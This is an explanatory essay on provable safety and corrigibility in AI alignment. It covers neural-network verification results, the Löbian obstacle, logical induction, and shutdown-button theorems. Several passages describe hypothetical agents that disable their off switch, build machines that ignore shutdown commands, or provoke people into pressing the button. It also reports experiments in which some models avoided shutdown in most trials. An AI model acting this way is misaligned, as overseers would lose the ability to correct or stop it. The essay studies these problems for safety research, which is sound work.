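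To the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough, the paper replies that an AI could only threaten humanity if it could carry out complicated plans reliably. That would require an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is only partly convincing. An AI that wants to seize power needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed, whereas a safety proof needs a model that covers every plan that could cause a catastrophe. The AI's model might also be impossible for people to read. The paper also argues that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and explicit assumptions are easier to criticise, but they are no more likely to be true.

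### Proving things about an AI's design

A proof about a system *S* could concern an AI's own design (including the changes it makes to itself), the behaviour of an already trained network, or the programs and plans that an AI produces. These require quite different work, and people who talk about "provably safe AI" don't always specify which they mean.

The designers of an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself could require it to adopt a new version only after proving that the new version satisfies the specification and will apply the same test to its own successors. If the first version is safe, all the later ones are too, by the same reasoning that showed the tank stays between 45 and 55. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, works roughly this way, but it looks for a proof that a change will improve its expected score rather than a proof that the change is safe.

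Proof is attractive here because small doubts would otherwise accumulate. If each rewrite had a 99.9% chance of keeping the AI safe, the chance that it stayed safe through 1,000 rewrites would be only about 37%. A proof would have to cover every successor, including ones the original designers never see. Writing one would also require a design to reason about. Developers of today's leading AI systems have a training procedure and the enormous list of numbers it produced, but not a design in the relevant sense.

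### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Other researchers start with those numbers, known as parameters, and try to prove something about how a trained network behaves. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe an annual contest between programs that attempt this. Each task consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the outputs. Within a time limit, the program must either prove that the condition holds for every permitted input or find an input that violates it. A typical condition is that an image classifier gives the right label to every image that differs only slightly from a particular photograph.

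The best programs calculate limits on each layer's output from the limits on the layer before. These limits are often too loose to be useful at first. Suppose two parts of a network each compute the input *x*, and the final output is the difference between them, which is always 0. If *x* is between 0 and 1, a program that considers each part separately can conclude only that the output is between −1 and 1. If it cuts the range of *x* in half and considers each half separately, it can narrow this to between −0.5 and 0.5, and more cuts will narrow it further. Real programs track some of the connections between parts, so they need fewer cuts, but the number of pieces can still grow exponentially.

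The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of the contest's properties for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some properties allowed changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image.

α,β-CROWN did less well on vision transformers, which classify images using the type of architecture behind today's language models. The two in the contest had between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, roughly 1,800 times fewer than VGG-16, and labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each colour value in an image could change by at most 1/255 of its range. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. The comparison with VGG-16 is a bit unfair, because the designers had removed the easiest transformer tasks. Still, the number of parameters is clearly not the only thing that makes a network hard to verify. The leading language models are probably thousands of times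 larger than VGG-16.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One network in the contest had to resist changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value. It labelled 57% of the ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it would resist such changes for only 35% of them.

The cersyve tasks are closer to the tank example. Instead of the interval from 45 to 55, a small neural network marks out the states that are supposed to be safe. The designers combined this network with the controller and a model of the controller's surroundings, so the proof covers what happens next as well as what the network outputs. The combined system has between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. To prove a certificate correct, the verifier must show that every state inside the boundary is acceptable and that the system never crosses the boundary from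 inside. Three programs solved all 12 tasks, proving six certificates correct and finding counterexamples to the other six. The systems had two to six state variables, whereas an AI acting on the internet would need a vastly larger model.

The contest's closest benchmark to a chatbot had 1,080 properties to check, all about recognising certain kinds of sentence, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model first turned each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then classified them. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. Each proof covers only the small classifier, and only for a specified set of inputs. It doesn't apply if the language model turns an unusual wording of the question into numbers outside that set.

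The contest's organisers hope to require programs to produce proofs that others can check, but they don't yet, so the verifier is part of the trusted base. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, reported that it had proved all 200 of the transformer properties. The organisers can refute a reported proof if another program finds a counterexample, but the designers of the transformer tasks had already removed any properties for which they could find counterexamples themselves. Ladner and colleagues therefore can't tell from the contest whether ACT is better than α,β-CROWN on these networks or wrong. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, and its creators wrote it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. If it produced checkable proofs, people could verify its results without having to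 trust the code or whoever wrote it.

There is also an implementation gap between the system a theory describes and the system that is built. Many verification methods treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. A property proved for the exact network might therefore not hold for the one that runs, if an output is very close to the limit the property sets.

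Verifying a trained network means proving that it satisfies the condition for every input in a stated set. But the sets in these image tasks are tiny regions around individual pictures. Extending such results to a dangerous AI would require bigger computers, and somebody would also have to write down a condition that a network satisfies only if it isn't planning to seize power.

### Accepting work from an AI that nobody trusts

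It may be easier to require proofs about a network's outputs than about the network itself. This approach builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a proof that it obeys the recipient's rules, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to require AI systems to supply such proofs for the code they write and the actions they recommend.

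Suppose the engineer asks an untrusted AI for a better way to control her original tank, before the leak. It suggests switching the pump off at 52 instead of 50, and supplies the interval from 47 to 57 as a certificate. A checker can confirm that the current level is in this interval, that no permitted demand can move the level out of it, and that the whole interval lies between 40 and 60. The engineer can then install the new controller. If the AI had suggested switching the pump off at 58, whether by mistake or to cause a flood, the checker would have rejected any certificate, because the level could go from 57 to 62 when nobody was using water.

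Tegmark and Omohundro would put such checks into hardware. Computer chips would run a program only if it came with an acceptable proof, and machines that make DNA would produce a sequence only with a proof that it was safe. They expect neural networks to discover useful algorithms, which AI would then rewrite as ordinary code with proofs attached. The powerful systems that people deployed would generally not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify.

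This would be an enormous change from how companies build AI today. Even verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort". They were relying on AI to make proofs much easier to produce. That part of the plan looks reasonable, because the best AI systems proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022, and AI provers have become much stronger since. But people would still need to work out how to turn a large language model into readable code, and how to protect the checks from physical tampering, which attackers have already used to get into formally verified systems.

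This approach works only if nothing the AI produces takes effect until the checker has accepted it. If the AI can't find a proof, its proposal is rejected and people lose whatever benefit it would have brought. That failure is fairly safe if doing nothing is safe. In the tank it isn't, because the water will run out if the pump stays off while the engineer waits for a proof, so she needs a default controller with a proof of its own.

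The AI would also keep some freedom. Any switching point from 45 to 55 can pass the check if the starting level is suitable, so an AI that wanted the town to be short of water in a drought could always propose 45. This hardly matters with a tank, but the specification would leave open many more details of a very capable AI's plans, and the AI's goals could influence all of them.

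## Theorems used to gain understanding

A proof checker can accept an AI's million-line proof that a water tank's controller is safe, and a town can use the controller, without anyone having to understand tanks better than before. Mathematicians usually want more. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) argues that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding, and quotes the geometer William Thurston, who measured mathematicians' success by whether their work helps people think more clearly.

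Some alignment researchers value theorems for this reason, which puts them between the people who want clear concepts and the people who want certificates. They do want proofs, but mainly as evidence that whoever wrote them understands the subject. They can also learn from a theorem that isn't about any real system. This helps to explain how MIRI could publish so much mathematics even though Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online resources for their book, answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*

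### Proof as evidence of understanding

In August 2019, Rohin Shah asked on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, whether people really thought that powerful AI required guarantees close to proof. He distinguished the claim that building such an AI without a proof would be irresponsible, given the stakes, from the claim that doing so would almost inevitably cause a catastrophe. Shah was unsure about the first claim and disagreed with the second. He had met people who seemed to accept the second but turned out, on further discussion, to hold only the first.

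John Wentworth replied that he did believe the second claim. He compared a powerful AI to a genie that can find loopholes its owner would never think of. An intuitive argument and a few tests would not persuade him that a wish had no loopholes. But he didn't think the proof itself would contribute much. He described his view as "the proofs being evidence of understanding". People who couldn't prove anything about a system probably wouldn't understand it well enough to predict whether it was safe, and that lack of understanding, rather than the missing proof, would doom them.

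Wentworth's example was a program that sorts a list of numbers. One simple method takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its correct place among those already sorted. After every insertion, the numbers handled so far are in order. A programmer has to see this to invent the method, and it is also the main step in proving that the method always works. Wentworth expected alignment to be similar. The hard part would be working out what "aligned" means, and a team of experts could then produce the proofs in a year or two.

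Shah thought the proofs would remain much harder than the tests. Someone can test whether Bob is manipulating Alice by looking at their conversations, but a proof that Bob will never manipulate anyone has to cover every conversation he could have. Shah also doubted that words like "deception" have exact definitions. People can reliably recognise extreme cases, which is enough for a test, but a proof also has to settle the borderline cases.

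He also pointed out that engineers rely heavily on wind tunnels and crash tests. Wentworth answered that engineers start by understanding what they are building, and use tests to catch overlooked phenomena and simple mistakes such as mixed-up units. They often make a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but nobody knows which number in an AI system to double to make it safer. This describes mature engineering well, but it is less accurate about how engineering develops, since the bridge-builders of the 1870s built many bridges before they understood them well.

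Sorting is also a favourable example for Wentworth, because "in order" has an exact definition. People understand poison well enough to keep bleach away from children, but they couldn't prove a theorem about it. So the lack of a proof is strong evidence of confusion only where the subject allows proofs, and Wentworth and Shah disagreed about this. Shah observed that he catches flights without a proof or trial and error. He granted that proof may be the only source of confidence against an adversary, as seems partly true in computer security, but thought people could find other good reasons to believe that an AI would not become an adversary. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he also says that AI systems are likely to fail in smaller ways before they cause extinction, and that people will presumably learn from those failures.

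Another participant in the 2019 discussion thought a rough argument that an AI might be dangerous was enough reason not to switch it on. But he wanted any argument for switching it on to rest on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, that together rule out catastrophe. He didn't expect a proof that "the AI will do good", but he wanted proofs of supporting claims, such as limits on how often a learning system makes certain errors.

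A proof is evidence of understanding only if people rarely obtain one without understanding. This was a safe assumption until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken weakened it by using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. AI provers weaken it much further. If a company asked an AI to prove a safety theorem and nobody could explain why it was the right theorem, the company might have a valid proof, but it would not have the understanding Wentworth was asking for.

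### Ten thousand rewrites

MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* quotes a September 2005 mailing list message in which Yudkowsky gave a separate reason for wanting proofs, that small risks accumulate when an AI rewrites itself many times. If the risks are independent, an AI has a 99% chance of staying safe through 10,000 rewrites only if the risk from each is about one in a million.

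The steps of a formal proof don't accumulate risk in this way. If the axioms are consistent, Yudkowsky wrote, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because "There are no independent sources of failure." (The axioms actually have to be true, since a consistent theory can still prove false things.) Suppose a single proof covers all the rewrites, and there is a 1% chance of a mistake in something they share, such as the axioms, the checker or the specification. The chance of failure is then about 1%, whether the AI rewrites itself ten times or ten thousand times.

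This works only if a machine checks the proof. When people check a proof by reading it, every line is another chance for a mistake. MIRI gives the example of a digital signature scheme that Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007 with a four-page proof of security. The proof contained an unnoticed error, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break. Hardware faults could still affect a machine checker, but they could occur independently on each run, so repeating the check on several machines would make this risk very small.

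This probably overstates the contrast. The one-in-a-million figure depends on an AI without proofs making independent mistakes, but an AI that judged every rewrite by the same informal method might make the same mistake every time or none at all. Still, the argument is right that a small recurring risk needs a different kind of evidence from a small risk that people take once.

Yudkowsky didn't expect a computer to find such proofs by brute force. He compared them to proofs that a processor's design is correct, in which people choose the lemmas (intermediate results) and a machine verifies them. Choosing good lemmas takes understanding, so people who wanted these proofs had a reason to study how an AI could reason about its successors.

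### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI researchers tried to specify an AI that approves its successors by proof, but the most obvious design didn't work. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) explains why. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Let *T* be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. Suppose an agent takes an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule, with the same theory and the same definition of "safe". It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because the point of a faster successor is that it will find actions the original can't foresee. The agent needs a general argument:

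1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The first line follows from the successor's design. The second seems harmless, since the agent already relies on *T* whenever it acts. But the agent can use the second line only if *T* proves it, so *T* has to prove "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*" for every statement *φ* of the form "this action is safe".

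Martin Löb showed in 1955 that *T* can prove "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*" only if *T* also proves *φ* itself. To see why, suppose that *T* does prove "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*". Kurt Gödel had discovered how to construct sentences that refer to their own provability, and his method yields a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *φ*". The following reasoning can take place inside *T*:

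1. Assume that *T* proves *L*.
2. Then *T* also proves that *T* proves *L*, because checking a proof is a mechanical procedure that *T* can describe.
3. Since *L* is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *φ*", *T* can combine these two results to prove *φ*.
4. If *T* proves *φ*, then *φ*. So *φ* is true.

This establishes, within *T*, that if *T* proves *L*, then *φ*. This statement is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L*. The assumption in the first step, that *T* proves *L*, is therefore true, and *T* can prove it, so *T* proves *φ*.

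If *T* proved the second line of the agent's argument for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including flooding the town. If *T* doesn't prove that line, the agent can't use the argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, undermines the idea of an AI that keeps itself safe by proving each rewrite safe before adopting it. Human designers who trust *T* can conclude that the whole chain of rewrites would be safe, but the AI can't reach that conclusion using only *T*.

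The problem is more serious than some safe rewrites lacking a proof, because a cautious AI could do without those. Another response is for the designers to instruct the AI to accept any successor with the same test. The AI would then follow that instruction instead of applying its test, and the instruction wouldn't cover a successor with a better system of logic.

The designers could instead use a stronger theory. Let *T*<sub>1</sub> be *T* plus the axiom that everything *T* proves is true, let *T*<sub>2</sub> add the same axiom about *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent using *T*<sub>10</sub> can approve a successor using *T*<sub>9</sub>, which can approve one using *T*<sub>8</sub>. But the chain ends after ten replacements, and each new version has less trust in proofs than the one before, even though the AI is supposed to be improving. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid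 the obstacle, but said these only partly resolved the underlying puzzles.

The result showed that trusting a successor's goals is different from trusting its reasoning. The successor in the example has the right goal, and the agent still can't approve it. People routinely trust their own future reasoning without knowing what they will conclude, so either they are making a mistake or good reasoning involves something besides proof in a fixed theory. In the LessWrong discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper, a participant conceded that it was neither obvious nor certain that work on the obstacle would help anyone build a safe AI. But he thought people learn more from finding out whether a proof goes through than from purely verbal argument. The obstacle is a good example, because the agent's three-line argument sounds convincing and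 the problem appears only when someone tries to prove the second line.

Nobody could use the theorem to certify an AI. It concerns an idealised agent that acts only on proofs, and such an agent would rarely act because most useful facts about the world are uncertain. It also assumes a definition of "safe", so an agent that overcame the obstacle could reliably pass on a terrible goal. Paul Christiano, who helped refine the result at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, later wrote that he was not convinced that stable self-improvement was an especially important safety problem. He expected an AI with human-level reasoning to handle it as a special case of making decisions while uncertain about logical facts.

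### Probabilities for mathematical statements

MIRI's best-known result on that kind of uncertainty is *Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such a reasoner would be certain whether a very distant digit of π is a 7. A sensible person who couldn't calculate the digit would put the chance at about 10%, but the standard theory doesn't explain why that is better than 50%.

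Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a market in which a share pays one dollar if a mathematical statement is true, and the reasoner's probabilities are the prices. They required that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. If the reasoner kept pricing claims that a distant digit is a 7 at 50 cents, a trader could keep selling shares and make an average of 40 cents on each. The researchers found an algorithm that meets this requirement, and proved that the requirement implies many properties that people had wanted for separate reasons, including a form of trust in the reasoner's own future judgements.

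This is probably the clearest case of MIRI replacing a confusion with a definition. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of the guarantees apply only in the long run. A reasoner could meet the requirement and still make bad judgements for a very long time, so the guarantees would provide little assurance on a first critical try.

Probabilities also helped with the original problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically. He didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors. Twelve years later, *Understanding Trust* sketched basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected value. This is progress, though it is slow compared with progress in building AI.

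### Formalising the wrong concept

Proving theorems can also make people think they understand more than they do. Suppose a researcher defines a system's goal as the state it reaches from the largest number of starting points. The definition is precise, and she could prove many theorems about it. But it implies that a marble in a bowl has the goal of reaching the bottom, because the marble ends up there wherever it is released. Her theorems would be true, but they wouldn't be about goals in the sense that matters for alignment.

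*Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (Shimi, 2021) describes how researchers fall into this trap. Shimi, who has a doctorate in theoretical computer science, writes that mathematics looks more like real work to him than talking does. When an informal argument fails, he feels tempted to invent a definition quickly and study that instead. The relief of doing mathematics again makes it easy to forget to check whether the definition fits the original idea. He admits making this mistake with "goal-directedness", which Wentworth pointed out. He had also written a post arguing that he didn't need to look at what the concept was for, but later decided he was wrong.

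Researchers can also go wrong by judging a definition as mathematicians would. Shimi thinks most good formalisations in alignment use fairly basic mathematics, such as graphs and probability distributions. A researcher who insists on elegance or generality may leave out a messy detail that matters, or spend months extending a definition to cases that will never arise.

He recommends several precautions:

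- Imagine that the definition has turned out to be wrong, and look for the reason. Shimi searched for cases where his own definition could barely distinguish a goal from its opposite.
- List things that are clearly examples of the concept and things that clearly aren't. A chess program and a marble would have been enough to expose the definition above.
- Start with one use for the concept, work out what that use requires, and then repeat this for others. A commenter compared the process to locating a point on a map by triangulation, and thought that fewer than three uses would rarely be enough.
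- Build several simple models that contradict each other, so that nobody can adopt one of them without further thought.
- Refuse to write any mathematics for a while.

The last suggestion came from Garrabrant, who told Shimi that he keeps his ideas vague until they settle into their final mathematical form. Garrabrant is the lead author of *Logical Induction*, which suggests that delaying formalisation doesn't prevent formal results. Shimi gives the opposite advice to researchers from philosophy and most of the social sciences. He thinks they already distrust formalisation enough and should build more mathematical models.

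### How stating a theorem exposes an assumption

Researchers who favour early formalisation can reply that people often don't notice an assumption until they try to state a theorem. Someone trying to prove that a sorting program "always returns a list in order" may realise that deleting every number would also satisfy this, since an empty list is in order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

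In 1979, Michael Rabin described an encryption system based on a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes. The sender squares the message, divides by *n* and transmits the remainder. The recipient, who knows the primes, can use them to find the square root. As MIRI recounts, Rabin proved that an attacker who could efficiently break the system could also efficiently factor *n*, which people believe is very hard for large numbers.

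A small example shows how the proof works. Let *n* be 77, and suppose an attacker has a machine that finds square roots in this system. He picks 10, squares it to get 100, and divides by 77, which leaves a remainder of 23. He then uses the machine to find a square root of 23. The possible answers are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the machine returns 45, he subtracts 10 to get 35, which has the factor 7 in common with 77, so he has found one of the primes. An answer of 32 also works, because 22 and 77 have the factor 11 in common. The other two answers don't give him a factor, but he can try again with a different number.

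Ron Rivest soon pointed out that if an attacker can trick the recipient into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice, the recipient does the machine's job. The attacker sends 23, receives 45 and learns the secret primes, so the argument that proves the system secure also shows how to break it. Rabin's theorem was true, but it didn't cover attackers who can see decrypted messages. Because the claim was exact, Rivest could identify what was missing, and cryptographers later wrote stronger definitions of security that account for such attackers.

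This supports early formalisation, provided that people treat the first definition as something to attack. But fixing one omission doesn't reveal the next. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA encryption by sending it faulty messages and studying the error messages it returned. Cryptographers have improved their definitions over decades, partly by learning from attacks on deployed systems. Shimi's precautions are meant to find the same kinds of mistake on paper, and nobody knows how many they would miss.

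## Two test cases: accepting shutdown and having a world model

Working on paper, alignment researchers have found several mistakes while trying to define corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone. They have also tried to state precisely the idea that a capable agent must contain a model of its world. Researchers have now proved theorems about both, so we can compare the results with the original questions.

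### A button the agent doesn't mind

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined somebody with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it was turning against people. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

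Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper Armstrong co-wrote, tested a version of this idea. They used "corrigible" broadly. A corrigible AI tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves all of this in any AI it builds. They couldn't formalise the whole notion, so they studied an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted the agent to:

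1. shut down if somebody presses the button;
2. not try to prevent anyone from pressing it;
3. not press the button itself, or get somebody else to;
4. build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Suppose the agent values normal operation at 10 and shutdown at 2, and expects a 50% chance that somebody will press the shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, its expected value is 6. If it can disable the button by giving up 1, it gets 9, so it does. Raising the value of shutdown to 20 would be worse, because the agent might then do something harmful on purpose to make people press the button. The value of shutdown has to be exactly 10, and it has to change whenever the value of normal operation changes, for instance if the agent wins a lottery.

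Soares and colleagues therefore added a correction term. Let *U*<sub>N</sub> be the agent's normal utility, *U*<sub>S</sub> a utility that rewards shutting down, and *a* the agent's first action, which it takes before anyone decides whether to press the button. The agent maximises *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*) if somebody does, where

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*].

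In the example, *f* is 10 − 2 = 8, so shutdown is worth 2 + 8 = 10 and the agent is indifferent. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, because *f* doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards. They also proved that it won't sacrifice anything, however small, just to change the chance of a press.

Unfortunately, this also means that the agent won't give up any normal utility to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey shutdown commands would lower its normal utility by 1. If the machines ignored a shutdown command, the result would be a disaster worth −90 under *U*<sub>S</sub>.

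| Machines | Normal operation | Shutdown before correction | Correction | Shutdown after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey shutdown | 9 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Ignore shutdown | 10 | −90 | 100 | 10 |

The agent chooses the machines that ignore shutdown. The correction compensates it for the disaster, and would do so however bad the disaster was.

Another flaw in the construction is that the agent chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch, which it values at 5, or build an arm that presses the button after tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press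 the button.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) likewise found that utility indifference removes an agent's incentive to influence the shutdown instruction but doesn't fully motivate it to preserve the mechanisms that make shutdown work.

Soares and colleagues didn't solve their problem, but they learned something about the concept of corrigibility. An agent that will give up nothing to stay correctable builds uncontrollable machines, and one that will give up anything might spend all its resources repeatedly checking its off switch. The informal notion of corrigibility doesn't specify how much to give up between these extremes, and few people would have noticed the omission without trying to write down a utility function. They also point out that "shut down" is unclear for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby,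 but dismantling the building safely would require part of the agent to keep running for days.

### What a shutdownable agent has to give up

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley published three theorems that don't depend on any particular utility function. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed. The agent's choice affects only the probability that the button is pressed, not what happens if it is or isn't.

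Most of the first theorem's six conditions are standard assumptions about rational choice, such as that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it thinks at least one step ahead. The most contentious is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tried to manipulate the button. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will always try to prevent a press, and one that prefers to be off will always try to cause one. The proof is simple, since each of these actions shifts probability towards the outcome the agent prefers.

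This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem makes such agents look rare. Suppose an agent discovers facts and, between two runs of the same length, prefers the one that yields more. If it is indifferent between finding three facts in a short run and three in a long one, it must prefer four in a long run to three in a short one, so it has a reason to keep running when those are its options. If each run can yield between zero and five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six.

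The third theorem concerns patient agents, which will accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. In some situations, these agents will also give up some progress now to control the shutdown button later, and the more patient they are, the more they will give up. This is a problem because patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

The theorems are useful as a list of assumptions, at least one of which a shutdownable agent must violate. They don't prove that such an agent is impossible. Thornley has explored giving up completeness, the second theorem's assumption that whenever an agent has no preference between two options, it is exactly indifferent. People often violate this assumption. For example, someone torn between two careers usually remains torn if one of them pays ten pounds more, which wouldn't happen if they were exactly indifferent.

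*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others to train agents like this. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button made the game last longer. Training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible in a game of any given length, and for choosing at random between short and long games. They learned to do both nearly perfectly.

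Thorstad objects that this imposes a "safety tax". Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. The trained agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5 coins, whereas an ordinary agent would always extend the game and get 100. The trained agent still gets the top score for "usefulness", because the researchers' measure compares it only with the best possible play at each length. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't what people usually mean by useful. The tax would probably be smaller where people decide how long the AI runs, which is the arrangement a shutdown button is supposed to protect.

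### The obedient dog

Thorstad also disputes what the first theorem shows about catastrophic risk. He narrows the problem to agents whose actions would cause an existential catastrophe, and asks only that they shut down on request and don't try to prevent the request. He doesn't mind if they encourage people to switch them off.

Thorstad's example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. In Thorstad's terms, the dog has an unconditional preference for eating it and a different preference conditional on the command. Thornley's model contains no such command. If a person can first ask the agent to shut down, the request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. An agent that cares about human wishes may also dislike defying a request, which would violate the assumption that the agent doesn't care about manipulation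 as such.

This is a good objection to anyone who treats the theorem as a prediction about trained AI systems. But both of Thorstad's escape routes require the agent to care about something close to what people care about, and people most need a shutdown button when training has failed to produce an agent like that. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent that is uncertain what satisfies people and tries to find out. If its designers had defined satisfaction badly, it might study which drugs produce the most satisfaction and resist being turned off before it could administer them. Thornley doubts that developers could be confident they had trained a strong and general aversion to manipulating the button, because manipulation is such a complicated concept.

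Thorstad adds that his dog doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. However, people bred dogs over thousands of years and could get rid of the ones that bit, and a first critical try would not allow any comparable process of selection.

Experiments don't yet settle the matter. Thorstad reviews one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad reasonably infers that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. But no model in these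 tests could have caused a catastrophe by resisting, so the results resemble Bob's good behaviour in the town.

### "Provably corrigible" agents

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims to have a design that meets all five of the 2015 requirements. Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, replaces the single utility function with five, in order of priority:

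- *Deference*: the agent gets +1 for proposing an action and waiting for a person's approval, and −1 for acting without approval or turning itself off.
- *Switch access*: it loses value if it changes the chance that the off switch will work.
- *Truthfulness*: it gets +1 if everything it tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
- *Low impact*: it loses value if it changes how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
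- *The task*: it gets whatever its ordinary work is worth, within fixed limits.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights chosen so that gains on lower priorities can't outweigh a loss on a higher one. Suppose the weights are 80 for deference, 42 for truthfulness, 41 for low impact and 1 for the task, whose value lies between −10 and 10. Acting without approval instead of waiting loses the agent 160 points for deference. The most it could gain is 84 from truthfulness, 41 from low impact and 20 from the task, or 145 in total, so it waits. This comparison leaves out the switch because waiting doesn't affect it. Nayebi proves that in a game with one round, every optimal agent of this kind waits for approval, preserves the switch and tells the truth.

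The agent waits because its designers reward it for waiting more than for anything else, so the theorem is mainly a check that the weights are large enough. The theorem is still useful because Nayebi's agent waits whatever each side knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024), where the setting comes from, shows that giving a person more information can make an ordinary assistant less willing to wait.

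A longer guarantee, covering many rounds, applies only to agents that care very little about future rewards. It uses a discount factor *γ*: the agent values a reward one round away at *γ* times its present value. The theorem requires each safety margin to be larger than 2*Bγ*/(1 − *γ*), where *B* is the sum of the four safety weights and the greatest possible value of the weighted task. One of the margins is always smaller than the low-impact weight. But *B* is more than four times that weight, because the other three safety weights are larger. The requirement can therefore be met only if *γ*/(1 − *γ*) is less than 1/8, which means *γ* must be less than 1/9. Such an agent values a reward five rounds away at less than a fifty-thousandth of its present value. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for more patient agents, but that also raises *B*, and *γ* must still be less than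 1/9. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the patient agents that worry Thornley.

The proofs also allow for errors in the five utilities, since an AI would have to learn them from data. Nayebi's abstract describes these as mean-squared errors, but the theorems limit the largest error over every possible history. Developers can estimate an average error by testing, but to find the largest one they would need to know how the AI behaves in untested situations. Nayebi regards this as the ordinary machine-learning problem of collecting good data, but on a first critical try it is most of the problem.

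Nayebi's property is also probably not what people meant by corrigibility. An agent that says only true things can still choose which truths to mention. If its task is worth more when a person approves, it has a reason to describe a plan's benefits accurately and leave out the risks. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that doesn't look for ways to mislead its programmers. They argued that penalising deception only encourages a clever agent to find methods the penalty doesn't cover, and compared the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread.

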